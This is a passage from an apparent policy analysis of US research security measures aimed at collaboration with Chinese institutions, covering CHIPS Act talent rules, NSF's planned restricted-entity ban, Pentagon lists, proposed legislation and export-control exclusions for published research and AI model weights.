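The right to inspect contracts matters more because agencies can use it to check what researchers certify. Under the U.S. Code, if a foreign contract interferes with or duplicates federally funded work, the agency can have the researcher replaced or removed, or it can reduce or end the award. The agency must show that its allegations are more likely true than not. Where practicable, it must also let the researcher reply and appeal before it takes final action. These safeguards don't bind employers, so they wouldn't have stopped the University of North Carolina from giving Yue Xiong 48 hours to resign.

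The reports of foreign money concern the university's finances, and they can reveal collaborations that the talent test misses. NSF adds up everything the university receives from one source during the year, including gifts in kind such as equipment time and research data. If Daniel's Beijing partners gave his university $30,000 of computing time and a dataset worth $25,000, the university would have to report the $55,000 total, even if the gift came through an intermediary. A university with nothing to report must file a report saying so. NSF can ask for the underlying contracts, and it intends to publish the disclosures, apart from confidential details.

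The Act also contains an early list-based ban. Companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list may not receive or take part in awards from NSF's technology directorate or from certain Commerce Department and manufacturing programmes. The ban applies only to those programmes and doesn't cover the universities on the 1286 list.

### The NSF office and the shared centre

NSF created the post of research security chief in 2020, and the Act made it permanent. The Act also required a Research Security and Policy office with at least four full-time staff, according to AAU's *The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (H.R. 4346) Research Security Provisions* (2022). The office writes policy, trains NSF's programme managers, advises universities and uses analytical tools to look for undisclosed ties in proposals.

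The office lost about half of its staff in 2025 to the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Its head, Rebecca Keiser, told a House hearing that December that it had gone from seven people to four, McKenzie reported in *Agencies Report on Research Security Progress* (2025). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, gave the earlier number as eight. The four included Keiser, who was also NSF's acting chief of staff.

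Representative Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, argued that NSF was breaking the law, which she read as requiring a chief and four others. MeriTalk reported that the office was meeting the minimum, which it put at four people in total. NSF seems to have accepted Sykes's count, since Keiser said another employee would transfer the following week to make the agency compliant.

Congress also wanted universities to have a place to share information about threats. In July 2024 NSF announced a five-year, $67 million programme called SECURE. The University of Washington leads the SECURE Center, which provides training, weekly briefings and other help. A second part, SECURE Analytics, studies risks and builds tools for checking potential partners. In July 2026, almost four years after the Act passed, Keiser (2026) told the House's select committee on China that the briefings had reached thousands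 of people and that the first version of ARGUS, a checking tool, would come out later that month.

In March 2026 the select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, demanded that NSF pause funding to the University of Washington and Texas A&M, which run SECURE and had received $50 million and $17 million of its funding. He objected that researchers at both universities had worked with people affiliated with the Chinese military, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Demands the National Science Foundation Suspend Award Funding for Texas A&M* (2026). In an April letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP's Democrats (2026) defended the programme, pointing out that former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice chaired the advisory board for its analytics arm. The talent rule doesn't cover all such collaborations, because researchers can work with people tied to the Chinese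 military without receiving anything in return.

### How far the Act protects open collaboration

Congress included a clause to stop agencies from using the talent rule against ordinary science. Section 19232 of the U.S. Code lists activities that an agency's policy on malign programmes "shall not prohibit":

- giving scholarly presentations, and publishing scientific information that the law doesn't otherwise control
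- taking part in international conferences, exchanges and research projects that involve "open and reciprocal exchange of scientific information"
- advising a foreign student, or writing a recommendation at the student's request
- other international activities that the agency considers appropriate.

Daniel's papers and conference talks clearly fit this list, but the clause adds little for him because unpaid co-authorship already falls outside the definition of a malign programme. The clause is more useful to someone who receives a benefit, such as free travel to a conference, and worries that an agency will read the definition too broadly.

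The protection has a large exception for activities that an institution or talent programme on the 1286 lists has "funded, organized, or managed". An agency could therefore forbid grantees to attend a conference that a listed university organises. The statute doesn't settle whether the exception covers a joint paper. If a listed university pays the salary of Daniel's co-author and provides the laboratory, NSF could argue that the university is funding the project. Daniel could reply that the clause refers to the activity he takes part in, not to everyone's salary.

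A more important limit is that the clause covers only policies made under the talent rule, so an agency can still restrict the same activity in another way. NIH grantees therefore can't rely on it to avoid asking permission for a foreign component, even if that component is a co-authored paper. The clause also doesn't cover NSF's planned ban on listed institutions, which isn't a talent policy. McKenzie reported on 4 December 2026 that the ban was still a proposal and that NSF had weakened its original plans. So far, universities have had to win such changes through lobbying, since the Act gives them no general right to collaborate.

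The non-discrimination clause, which has a similar scope, requires agencies to carry out the talent, training and contract-review rules in a way that "does not target, stigmatize, or discriminate against individuals" because of race, ethnicity or national origin. Congress passed it less than six months after Olsen ended the China Initiative. "Stigmatize" is an unusually broad word for a law, and it fits the complaint that the Justice Department had treated Chinese scientists as suspects.

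Under this clause, an agency may ask about a contract with a Chinese university but may not single out applicants with Chinese names for extra checks. The rule would have applied to Charles Lieber's contract with Wuhan the same way as to a Chinese-born professor's. But the rule will probably affect researchers of Chinese descent more often, because they are more likely to have worked in China and to receive offers from there. The clause doesn't prevent that and sets no penalty for an agency that breaks it.

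### Slow and uneven implementation

The White House was supposed to issue common guidelines on talent programmes by early February 2023. Its science adviser issued them a year late, on 14 February 2024, as *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* (Prabhakar, 2024). Agencies had until 9 August 2024 to start requiring the talent certification, and NSF met that deadline for new proposals. The Act also requires yearly certification from all senior/key personnel, but as of November 2025 NSF required it only from project leaders and co-leaders.

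Other agencies took longer. NIH's certification took effect on 25 January 2026, almost a year and a half after the deadline, according to the University of Montana's undated guide, *Talent Recruitment Programs*. The Pentagon hadn't released its certification process when the university wrote the guide. NSF missed the August 2023 deadline for the training requirement by more than two years, and NIH missed it by almost three.

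Republicans in Congress grew impatient with efforts to protect research. Rich McCormick, who chairs the House science committee's oversight panel, told a hearing in March 2025 that these efforts seemed to have had "limited success". He called federal rules too burdensome and too lenient, according to the House Science Committee's *Assessing the Threat to U.S. Funded Research* (2026). By December he saw progress, but according to McKenzie he complained that universities still found the guidance "confusing, inconsistent, or incomplete". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, saw no evidence that the administration had done anything substantive on research security that year.

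Lofgren's criticism seems too harsh, since NSF's training, contract and Confucius Institute rules took effect that month. But given the staff cuts, it is reasonable to doubt that anyone will check what researchers certify. Another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, asked in July 2026 how agencies could meet their obligations after losing money and people, according to COSSA's *House Select Committee on China Holds Hearing on Federal Research Security*. McCormick's two complaints can be reconciled, because a university has to collect certificates from hundreds of honest researchers, while someone who lies may never face a check.

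### How many researchers the rule has barred

No agency appears to have published how many researchers the talent rule has kept out of federal grants. The closest figures come from Keiser, who told the select committee that NSF, after referrals from its inspector general, had imposed 16 government-wide debarments or voluntary exclusions and 17 government-wide suspensions. It had also ended 20 awards, suspended 72, and recovered, redirected or protected more than $20 million.

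These figures are probably weak evidence about the talent rule. The inspector general also investigates undisclosed support, duplicated research and misuse of funds, and Keiser didn't say how many of the cases involved malign programmes or what period they covered. Some people may also be counted twice, since an agency can suspend a researcher and later debar them.

Even an exact count of cases would miss most of the rule's effect. Someone like Ruth will probably end her contract, refuse to sign one or stop applying for federal money, and none of these choices produces a case. The count could be low because the rule deters people, because few ever had such contracts, or because agencies rarely catch those who lie.

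### What the Act leaves alone

The talent rule, like the disclosure rules, applies regardless of what a project studies. It treats Ruth and Daniel differently only because of Ruth's obligations to Hangzhou.

Two lesser-known provisions, both included in AAU's summary, deal more directly with the subject of the research. One requires NSF to have applicants address ethical and societal considerations. NSF must also explain what counts as a "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risk". It could use this provision to ask Daniel what might go wrong if his model improved faster than people could check it. The other requires NSF to plan for research areas that may involve controlled or classified information, including in key technology areas. Neither provision forbids a line of research, but the first lets NSF ask about danger as well as foreign ties.

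The Act also does little about unpaid collaboration. A university might have to report a valuable gift from Beijing, but its researchers can go on sharing methods and writing papers with their colleagues there.

A larger gap is that the provisions, like other funders' rules, don't cover privately funded work. If Ruth lost her chance of an NSF grant, she could join an AI company with no federal awards and keep her summer job in Hangzhou, if the company agreed.

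## Bans on working with listed Chinese institutions, 2025 to 2026

Under the talent rule, Daniel can write NSF-funded papers with his colleagues in Beijing because nobody there gives him anything in return. The newer bans depend on his colleagues' employer. If it is on a restricted-party list, the American funder won't pay for the collaboration, regardless of its topic or how open it is.

The Pentagon has been under a ban on working with listed Chinese institutions since fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025. NSF announced its own ban in July 2026 but had not put it into force by early December. Meanwhile, the White House budget office and some members of Congress wanted to restrict such work at every agency.

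### From weighing risks to checking names

Both agencies used to judge partnerships one at a time. In 2023, the Pentagon adopted a decision matrix that sorts a researcher's foreign ties by seriousness. Depending on the tie, the reviewer can reject the proposal, require or suggest safeguards, or do nothing. A listed partner counted heavily against a project but didn't always end it. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, says in *Restricted Parties* that agencies treat work with listed organisations as high risk and may freeze an award or require specific safeguards.

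NSF introduced the TRUST (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency) framework in 2024, starting with proposals on quantum technology. Its reviewers check the researchers' current foreign posts and funding, any failure to disclose them, and whether the project has foreseeable national security uses. The third check concerns the research itself, which most research security rules ignore. Under TRUST, NSF could in principle accept a worrying partner on a harmless project, or ask for safeguards on a sensitive one.

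The two approaches apply different tests:

case by case: fund the project if its benefits outweigh the risk left after safeguards

by list: don't fund the collaboration if the partner is listed

NSF explained the change in a letter to researchers on 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (NSF 26-022). The agency had concluded that safeguards were not sufficient when a partner was listed. It also wanted to match the Pentagon's approach and reduce paperwork.

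The point about paperwork has some merit, because a university can check a name in minutes, while two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a project has military uses. A ban that names institutions can also give researchers fair warning, which Gang Chen never had. But under a list, a project's benefits no longer count. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, which carries the opening of a report in *Science*, describes NSF as abandoning its attempt to balance benefits against risks.

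NSF could still use TRUST for partners that aren't on any list, but the ban would apply to listed partners regardless of the project's subject.

### The Pentagon's ban and the 1286 list

By law, the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that involves any institution on its 1286 list. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, reports that the ban covers grants, contracts and other assistance to universities. It also forbids the use of equipment from listed institutions and applies to all employees of the funded university. The ban therefore reaches many more people, including postdoctoral researchers, than the disclosure and talent rules, which mostly apply to senior/key personnel.

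The department has also warned researchers that collaborating with anyone affiliated with a listed institution "constitutes a compliance risk" and may hurt their eligibility for federal funding. Because that wording isn't limited to Pentagon projects, a cautious professor might stop writing with colleagues at listed institutions, even on work that another funder supports.

The Pentagon's list at first consisted mainly of institutions close to China's weapons industry, including the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with long-standing military ties. Later updates added dozens of military academies and defence laboratories, and in 2025 the Pentagon began listing civilian universities. In July 2026 it added Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University, which brought the total to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran.

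Kharon set out evidence of military ties at the new additions:

- A national laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials school took part in research on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles. At least five of the university's schools hold licences that recognise "military quality" research and products.
- Fudan signed a strategic cooperation agreement in July 2025 with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip company whose customers include the Chinese military. Two months later the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List.

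This is good evidence against the materials laboratory and the chip company, but much weaker evidence about a Fudan statistician or a language-model group at Shanghai Jiao Tong. The list covers them too because it applies to whole universities. Supporters of broad listings would answer that an American partner can't see what departments share with each other, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian researchers to help the armed forces. Timothy Heath, a former RAND analyst whom Kharon interviewed, thinks the new listings show that the Pentagon recognises how deep this cooperation is.

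More additions may follow. Nazak Nikakhtar, a lawyer and former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that governments tend to use a new power on easy targets first and then widen its use. In October 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's select committee on China, asked the Pentagon to add more institutions and talent programmes to the list.

### Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent on the 1260H list

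Some of China's most important AI research comes from companies, which the Pentagon lists separately from universities. It added Tencent to its 1260H list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. It expanded that list in June 2026, weeks before it updated the university list, and the new edition included Baidu and Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models.

Being on the 1260H list mainly keeps a company out of the Pentagon's supply chain and the few programmes that the CHIPS and Science Act closes to listed companies. An American professor can otherwise write a paper with an Alibaba engineer without breaking any rule attached to the list. NSF's planned ban would change this for NSF-funded work, because it would cover listed companies as well as universities.

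### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties by the end of the month. The order covered partnerships with organisations identified under federal law and with successors to Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres (Military Times, *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions*, 2026). The Pentagon said each university also had to assess whether it had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and end problematic partnerships. A university that failed to comply could lose eligibility for future federal research funding.

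The department didn't publish the universities' names, but Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* identified Harvard, MIT and Cornell among them. It also named the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory as funders the universities could lose. DARPA and the navy have supported AI research for decades.

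The Pentagon announced the results of the audits on 19 October. Universities had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese organisations of concern, according to a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Moolenaar called the collaborations dangerous and said the audits were a model for every institution.

Eighty collaborations across 30 universities is an average of fewer than three each. Universities may have already dropped most of their risky partners, or they may have cut ties only with institutions that were clearly listed. The total is a poor measure of how dangerous the partnerships were, because a student exchange and a missile project could each count as one collaboration. Universities also had only two weeks to report and their eligibility for federal money was at stake, so they had good reason to end anything doubtful and little time to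 defend a valuable project. The committee gave no figures by field, so it is unclear how many of the 80 involved AI.

### NSF's letter, clause by clause

As an example of how NSF's plan would work, suppose the professor in Ohio has her visiting post at Shanghai Jiao Tong and wants an NSF grant to study how language models learn from puzzles they write themselves.

**Funded collaboration.** The letter would stop NSF from supporting an organisation "if the purpose is to conduct research in collaboration with restricted entities". She couldn't propose a joint project with her Shanghai colleagues, even if they had their own funding. The ban would cover grants, contracts and other agreements.

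The same ban covers anyone a listed organisation employs, whatever their department or research. Doctoral students are a harder case because they may not be employees, but their university would probably still count as a partner in any joint project. If an employee moved to an unlisted university, researchers subject to the ban could work with them again.

**Appointments and support.** Senior/key personnel couldn't hold a position with a listed organisation, or receive research support from one, during the NSF award. This goes further than the first clause because it applies to the researcher rather than the project. She would have to give up the Shanghai post and the computing time even if her NSF project had nothing to do with China. Research money from Alibaba could also disqualify her, and so could an honorary title, because the letter makes no exception for unpaid positions.

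Senior/key personnel could not work with a listed organisation or its employees on research funded by the NSF award. They could still collaborate on research funded another way, but AI projects can be hard to keep separate. If a researcher developed a training method with NSF money and used it in a paper with colleagues at a listed organisation in Shanghai, NSF might decide that it had paid for part of the collaboration.

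Both she and an authorised official of her university would have to certify compliance when they applied. The university would also have to make sure its researchers followed the rule, and deal with any prohibited activity before it spent NSF money. It can leave much of the responsibility for disclosure forms to the researcher, but under this rule it would have to certify its own compliance.

The law firm Steptoe pointed out that NSF hadn't defined "research collaboration" in the letter, and the term might cover joint papers, shared data and visiting scholars. Steptoe also thought the reference to contracts could extend the ban to buying ordinary research tools or services from a listed company, and it couldn't tell whether the policy would apply to existing awards. Because a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, the firm advised universities to stop letting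 professors prepare NSF applications on their own and to send them all through a central office.

That advice is sensible for a university's lawyers, but it shows how an unclear ban could be applied more and more broadly. UCSF tells its researchers that unfunded collaborations and publications may be covered, depending on the funder's rules. A compliance officer who isn't sure whether two emails about a failed experiment are a collaboration has little reason to decide that they aren't.

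### Twelve lists, and who isn't on them

The ban would rely on 12 lists from seven agencies. Ohio State University counts 12 lists in the letter's appendix, and UCSF groups them under seven agency headings: the Departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, the Federal Communications Commission, and Customs and Border Protection. Summaries of the appendix give different totals because some count lists and others count agency headings. The Department of War heading, for example, includes two lists, 1260H and 1286.

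A researcher would need to check every list, since an institution could be missing from the Pentagon's university list but on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The lists also change at different times. A partner that was acceptable when she applied for a grant might not be a year later.

*Science* overstated the ban when it reported that NSF would bar work with "nearly all Chinese research institutions". China has about 3,000 universities and colleges, while the 1286 list has 130 institutions in three countries and the other lists contain many companies. The description is more accurate for the universities that American scientists most often want to work with, but it is still too strong, because Tsinghua University, one of the world's leading centres of AI research, was not listed in July 2026. The Chinese news site Guancha noted Tsinghua's absence in *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026),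 its digest of the *Science* report.

| University | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fudan | Added to the 1286 list that month |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Added to the 1286 list that month |
| The "Seven Sons", such as Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology | Among the early targets of the 1286 list |
| Tsinghua | Not listed |

Peking University was not one of the three civilian universities that the Pentagon added that month, but it or its laboratories could still be on one of the appendix's 11 other lists, some of which name individual laboratories or institutes. Anyone with a partner there would have to search the lists for both the university and the partner's laboratory.

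Tsinghua's absence from the list has some odd results. An NSF-funded chemist could work with Charles Lieber, whom a jury convicted of lying about his Chinese ties, because he moved to Tsinghua. If Wuyuan Lu is still at Fudan, where he became a professor after NIH questioned his disclosures, the same chemist couldn't work with him. The list isn't meant as a judgment of individuals. But the different treatment of Tsinghua's and Fudan's AI laboratories probably has more to do with how far the Pentagon has got with its list than with the danger of the research.

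### What NSF dropped and what it kept

NSF planned to put the ban into its new Guidance on Financial Assistance, which would replace the existing grants guide. It published a draft on 24 June 2026, two weeks before the letter, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NSF originally intended the new guidance to take effect on 1 October.

The draft also copied parts of a much larger proposal from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that would give political appointees approval over grants and let agencies cancel awards when priorities changed. NSF received more than 3,200 comments, and many commenters urged it to wait until OMB had finished. The American Council on Education's *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal* reports that the council and 24 other associations objected on 24 August. They complained, among other things, that the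 draft broadened restrictions on foreign collaboration.

In late October, NSF backed down on the OMB provisions (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*) but kept its China ban. It will consider any changes related to the provisions once OMB issues a final rule.

FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biology societies, gives the clearest comparison of the two drafts in comments it sent NSF on 24 November. In the revised draft, NSF removed "changes in priorities" as a reason to cancel an award and dropped a ban on using grants for publication costs. The June draft had also widened the definition of a malign talent programme, which alarmed the veterinary colleges represented by AAVMC. The revised draft returned to the definitions in the statute and kept the protection for conferences and exchanges that involve open and reciprocal sharing of science.

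NSF kept the ban on restricted entities but tied it to named government lists. FASEB welcomed this as the kind of "targeted, defined" measure it had asked for. McKenzie reported on 4 December that other research organisations still thought the restrictions could make compliance harder and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

Comments on the second draft closed on 27 November, and NSF had not finalized the ban as of early December. The ban may affect applicants anyway. The University of South Alabama tells its researchers that NSF has begun to incorporate the restrictions before full implementation. NSF can do that to some extent without a new rule, because its existing reviews let it demand safeguards or turn down risky proposals. But researchers who win grants before the ban takes effect have not yet had to certify that they have no listed partners.

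### A wider ban from the budget office

OMB's own proposal would restrict work with whole countries. According to the American Physical Society's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule*, federal money couldn't pay for research, data-sharing, travel or overheads on joint work with a "covered foreign country" unless a statute or the head of the agency expressly allowed it. Covered countries include those the government has designated as foreign adversaries and those under certain sanctions or security restrictions. The society warned that officials could read the section broadly enough to stop other international collaborations too.

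Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, recently moved from the University of California, Berkeley, to Tsinghua. NSF's plan would let grantees keep working with him because Tsinghua isn't listed, but OMB's rule would forbid it without special permission. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reported academics' warnings that the OMB rule could bring the two countries close to a "near-complete decoupling" in science.

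*Global Times* cited a *Washington Post* analysis of 50,000 public comments, about 88% of which opposed the rule. People who comment on proposed rules aren't a representative sample, but many of these commenters were scientists whom the rule would affect.

In September Congress stopped OMB from taking further action on the rule until 11 December. More than 100 organisations later complained that agencies were getting around the delay, according to *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026). They named NSF, NASA, and the Departments of Education, Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development. NSF has since backed away from most of the rule, at least for now. But FASEB noticed that NSF's draft refers to the government-wide rules on ending awards without specifying a version, so any changes OMB makes to those rules could apply to NSF grants without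 a new round of comments.

### Congress and the test of affiliation

Members of Congress have tried two ways of banning such work at every agency. Moolenaar sponsored the first, the SAFE Research Act, which the House included in its version of the 2026 defence bill in September 2025. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who worked with anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity", a category that covered China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Joint research, co-writing a paper and supervising a student would all have counted, including any from the previous five years.

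The test in the SAFE Research Act went much further than a list of institutions. Suppose a US researcher wrote a paper with colleagues at Tsinghua in 2023, using his own university's money. No list bars the partnership and no federal grant paid for the paper, but under the Act he could have lost all federal science funding. Ending the collaboration would not have spared him, because the paper was already published. US and Chinese researchers write thousands of AI papers together each year, so the Act's coverage of past work alone would have put many of them at risk.

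Peter Michelson, a physicist at Stanford, organised a protest letter that hundreds of his colleagues signed. Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025.

On 19 May 2026, Moolenaar introduced a narrower bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act; U.S. Congress, 2026). It went to the House science committee, and there is also a Senate text. The bill would mainly ban researchers from using federal research awards to "enter into, support, or carry out" a collaboration with an organisation on a government restricted list, or with people associated with one. Because the ban concerns how researchers spend federal money, Daniel's old paper wouldn't matter. His current work with Tsinghua would also be safe unless an agency listed the university.

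In June 2026 a member of Congress offered almost the same ban as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Defence bills pass nearly every year, so they attract proposals that might never get a vote alone. But members submit hundreds of amendments, and the Rules Committee decides which ones the House considers. On 19 October Moolenaar was still asking Congress to pass the SIRA Act, so the ban had not yet become law.

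| Measure | What it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban | Funding fundamental research with institutions on the 1286 list | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| NSF ban | NSF-funded work with organisations on 12 lists, and posts or support from them | Proposed as of early December 2026 |
| OMB rule | Federally funded work with covered countries, without special permission | Proposed; on hold until 11 December 2026 |
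| SAFE Research Act | Federal science funding for people who worked with affiliates of four countries | Left out of the 2026 defence act |
| SIRA Act | Federally funded work with listed organisations, at every agency | Not law as of October 2026 |

The first two measures would apply to about half of what universities spend on computer science research (Pentagon and NSF money divided by total spending in fiscal year 2024):

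$2.06 billion ÷ $3.96 billion = about 52%

NSF's clause on appointments would have effects beyond that share, because a professor who wants one NSF grant would have to give up any post at a listed institution.

### The dispute over bans

Moolenaar's Select Committee on the CCP has argued mainly that American taxpayers are paying for research that strengthens China's armed forces. In September 2025 it reported that about 1,400 papers from the previous two years had Pentagon funding and Chinese partners, and it tied more than half of them to China's defence sector. In an August 2026 statement on the audits, it added that universities had repeatedly ignored basic guidelines. On this view, case-by-case review has failed because reviewers approved the projects or never heard about the partners, and nobody faced consequences.

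The count is a serious problem for the view that the old system worked well. The Pentagon had its matrix for most of that period, yet its grantees kept publishing with institutions that build weapons. But the count shows only that the collaborations took place. To show harm, the committee would need evidence that the Chinese partners learned something important that wasn't in the published papers, or that American money and equipment were used to do work for them. Such harm is more plausible for a materials laboratory that tests missile parts than for a mathematics department.

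University groups agree that some partners are too risky and object mostly to how broad and vague the bans are. COGR's Kevin Wozniak argued that co-authorship isn't necessarily collaboration, although NIH treats it as one sign of it. Michelson went further and thinks NSF's policy and the OMB rule would only harm American science. That view is too sweeping because it ignores cases where a partner really is working on weapons. But AlShebli and colleagues found that joint AI papers have a citation advantage, which suggests that the ban would do some harm to science, even if selection explains part of the advantage.

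Denis Simon, a former executive vice chancellor of Duke Kunshan University in China, worries about who controls the lists. He told *Science* that NSF's policy would let Moolenaar press for anyone he liked to be added to the banned list, and that he expected this to happen. Three months later, Moolenaar asked for more names to be added. Once NSF adopts the lists, an official at another agency can end an NSF-funded collaboration by adding an institution, without considering whether the research was worth continuing. NSF could reduce this weakness by letting researchers apply for exceptions.

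The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against reviving the China Initiative, also opposed the SAFE Research Act. A rule about institutions avoids the crudest kind of profiling because it applies to grantees regardless of where they were born. It would still affect scientists of Chinese descent more, because they are the most likely to have old classmates, honorary posts or former students at listed universities. Many of the grant holders whom Xie and colleagues surveyed already meant to avoid federal funding, and a vague ban would give them another reason to do so.

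Chinese commentators have attacked the ban's legal logic. In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (2026), published in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu Dingkun wrote that three of the lists NSF relies on don't forbid joint research. The Entity List restricts exports and doesn't cover published fundamental research, the 1260H list concerns military supply chains, and the Federal Communications Commission's list bars certain products from the US market. UCSF similarly notes that the lists rest on different laws with different purposes.

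Hu is broadly right about those three lists. He doesn't discuss the 1286 list, which is aimed at research ties and already stops the Pentagon from funding joint work. His point also doesn't make NSF's ban unlawful, because a funder can set conditions that are stricter than the law. NSF would be using the names on the three lists without the lists' original legal effects. His argument works better as a criticism of the policy. An agency that decides a company's phone equipment is unsafe for American networks hasn't assessed whether the company's researchers are suitable co-authors, and the ban wouldn't require NSF to assess that either.

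Hu also argued that the ban would discourage work with unlisted partners and would fail to slow China, since Chinese science kept rising while joint papers fell. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security and weaponizing scientific cooperation. Chinese officials and state media have an interest in keeping access to American laboratories, but Western academics have made similar points. Some told Times Higher Education (*Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, 2026) that the "steady erosion" of research ties was harming both countries.

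Much of the disagreement is about what a Chinese partner gains from working with an American that it couldn't get elsewhere. In AI the alternatives are unusually good, because methods appear online within days and anyone can download models or pay for access to them. The Jerusalem Post reported that a Reuters review published in June 2026 described how Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of American AI models to train their own systems. They didn't need an American co-author to do this, so a ban on listed partners wouldn't have stopped them.

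## Export controls, sanctions and the exemption for published research

An American AI company that takes no federal money can ignore the funding bans, but it must obey export controls and sanctions. Export controls limit what people may send or show to foreigners, and sanctions limit whom they may deal with. Deliberate violations of either can lead to prison. Both mostly exempt published research, so the typical US–China co-authored paper breaks neither. But they treat unfinished work differently, and a paper is unfinished for most of the collaboration.

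### What the export rules leave out

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Whether someone needs a licence depends on what they are sending, where it is going and who will use it. But only things that are "subject to" the regulations can need a licence, and a great deal of research is not subject to them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information from the regulations. Technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. A researcher can publish it by posting it on an open website or distributing it at a conference open to anyone interested. The regulations also exclude material that a university teaches in its regular courses and anything in a published patent application.

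The exclusion for fundamental research covers technology and software that arise during the research and aren't public yet, provided the researchers intend to publish them. Its definition of fundamental research is close to the one in Directive 189 and requires that the researchers haven't accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". Unlike the directive, the exclusion applies regardless of who funds the work, so a company laboratory that publishes its results can rely on it as a university group can.

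### When a training method becomes controlled

Suppose Daniel, who writes papers with two colleagues in Beijing, finds a better way for a language model to write its own training problems. He plans to publish the method, and nobody has restricted the work. He can explain the method to them on a call and send them his code, because both come from fundamental research. If he sends them a draft that they will submit to a journal, the regulations treat it as already published, under a provision that expressly covers sending manuscripts, datasets and algorithms to "domestic or foreign co-authors".

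Other decisions would change the answer:

| What happens | Subject to the export rules? |
|---|---|
| Daniel tests the method and plans to publish everything | No |
| He uses a chip maker's confidential software in the experiments | The software still is |
| He accepts a sponsor's right to block publication | Yes, until the restriction ends |
| He publishes the paper but decides to keep the trained model's weights secret | The weights are, the paper isn't |
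| He later posts the weights for anyone to download and share | No longer |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In the fourth row, the weights become subject to the regulations when Daniel decides to withhold them, even if the file never leaves his computer. The sponsor in the third row may review a draft to remove its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without ending the exclusion.

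Items subject to the regulations often don't need a licence. Most AI training code is probably not on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items. Unlisted items go into a catch-all category called EAR99, and Americans can send those to most recipients in China without a licence. But they need one if the recipient is on the Entity List or the item is for certain military uses.

Because the export rules exclude published research, a researcher who discovered something dangerous could take it outside the rules by publishing it. The rules can therefore only slow the spread of information that its owners already want to keep private. They also depend on whether researchers intend to publish, which officials can rarely check while a project is under way.

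### Deemed exports

Under US regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer can make a deemed export by showing a foreign colleague a controlled design on a screen or describing it in conversation. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can see the same material as an American.

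The deemed export rule rarely matters to a university group that publishes its work, because research covered by the fundamental research exclusion cannot become a deemed export. A doctoral student from Wuhan can therefore work on a colleague's unpublished method. The rule matters much more to companies, which employ many foreign engineers and keep their best code secret.

Storing unclassified files on a foreign server generally doesn't count as exporting them if a company encrypts them end to end to the required standard and doesn't deliberately store them in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Giving someone the decryption key can require the same permission as giving them the files.

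### What an Entity List entry forbids

For most organisations on the Entity List, the licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including EAR99 items, which are not on the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department often reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

The entry doesn't forbid conversation or co-authorship. Beihang University, one of the "Seven Sons", is on the list, but export law would still let Daniel write an open paper with someone there because the research isn't subject to the regulations. He would need a licence to send Beihang a restricted chip, or code he had decided to keep secret. A funder might refuse to pay for the same paper, since NSF's planned ban uses the list for a different purpose.

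Publishers have misjudged export controls before. In 2019, after the Commerce Department listed the telecommunications company Huawei, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It soon reversed the decision after strong objections (The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026).

Some export rules apply to what Americans do rather than to what they send. Americans anywhere in the world need permission for specific activities that support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or certain foreign military-intelligence organisations. A researcher who did a project for a Chinese military-intelligence unit would probably still be subject to these rules even if they promised to publish it.

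### The control on model weights, and what came after it

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced AI models. The control covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the size:

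training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

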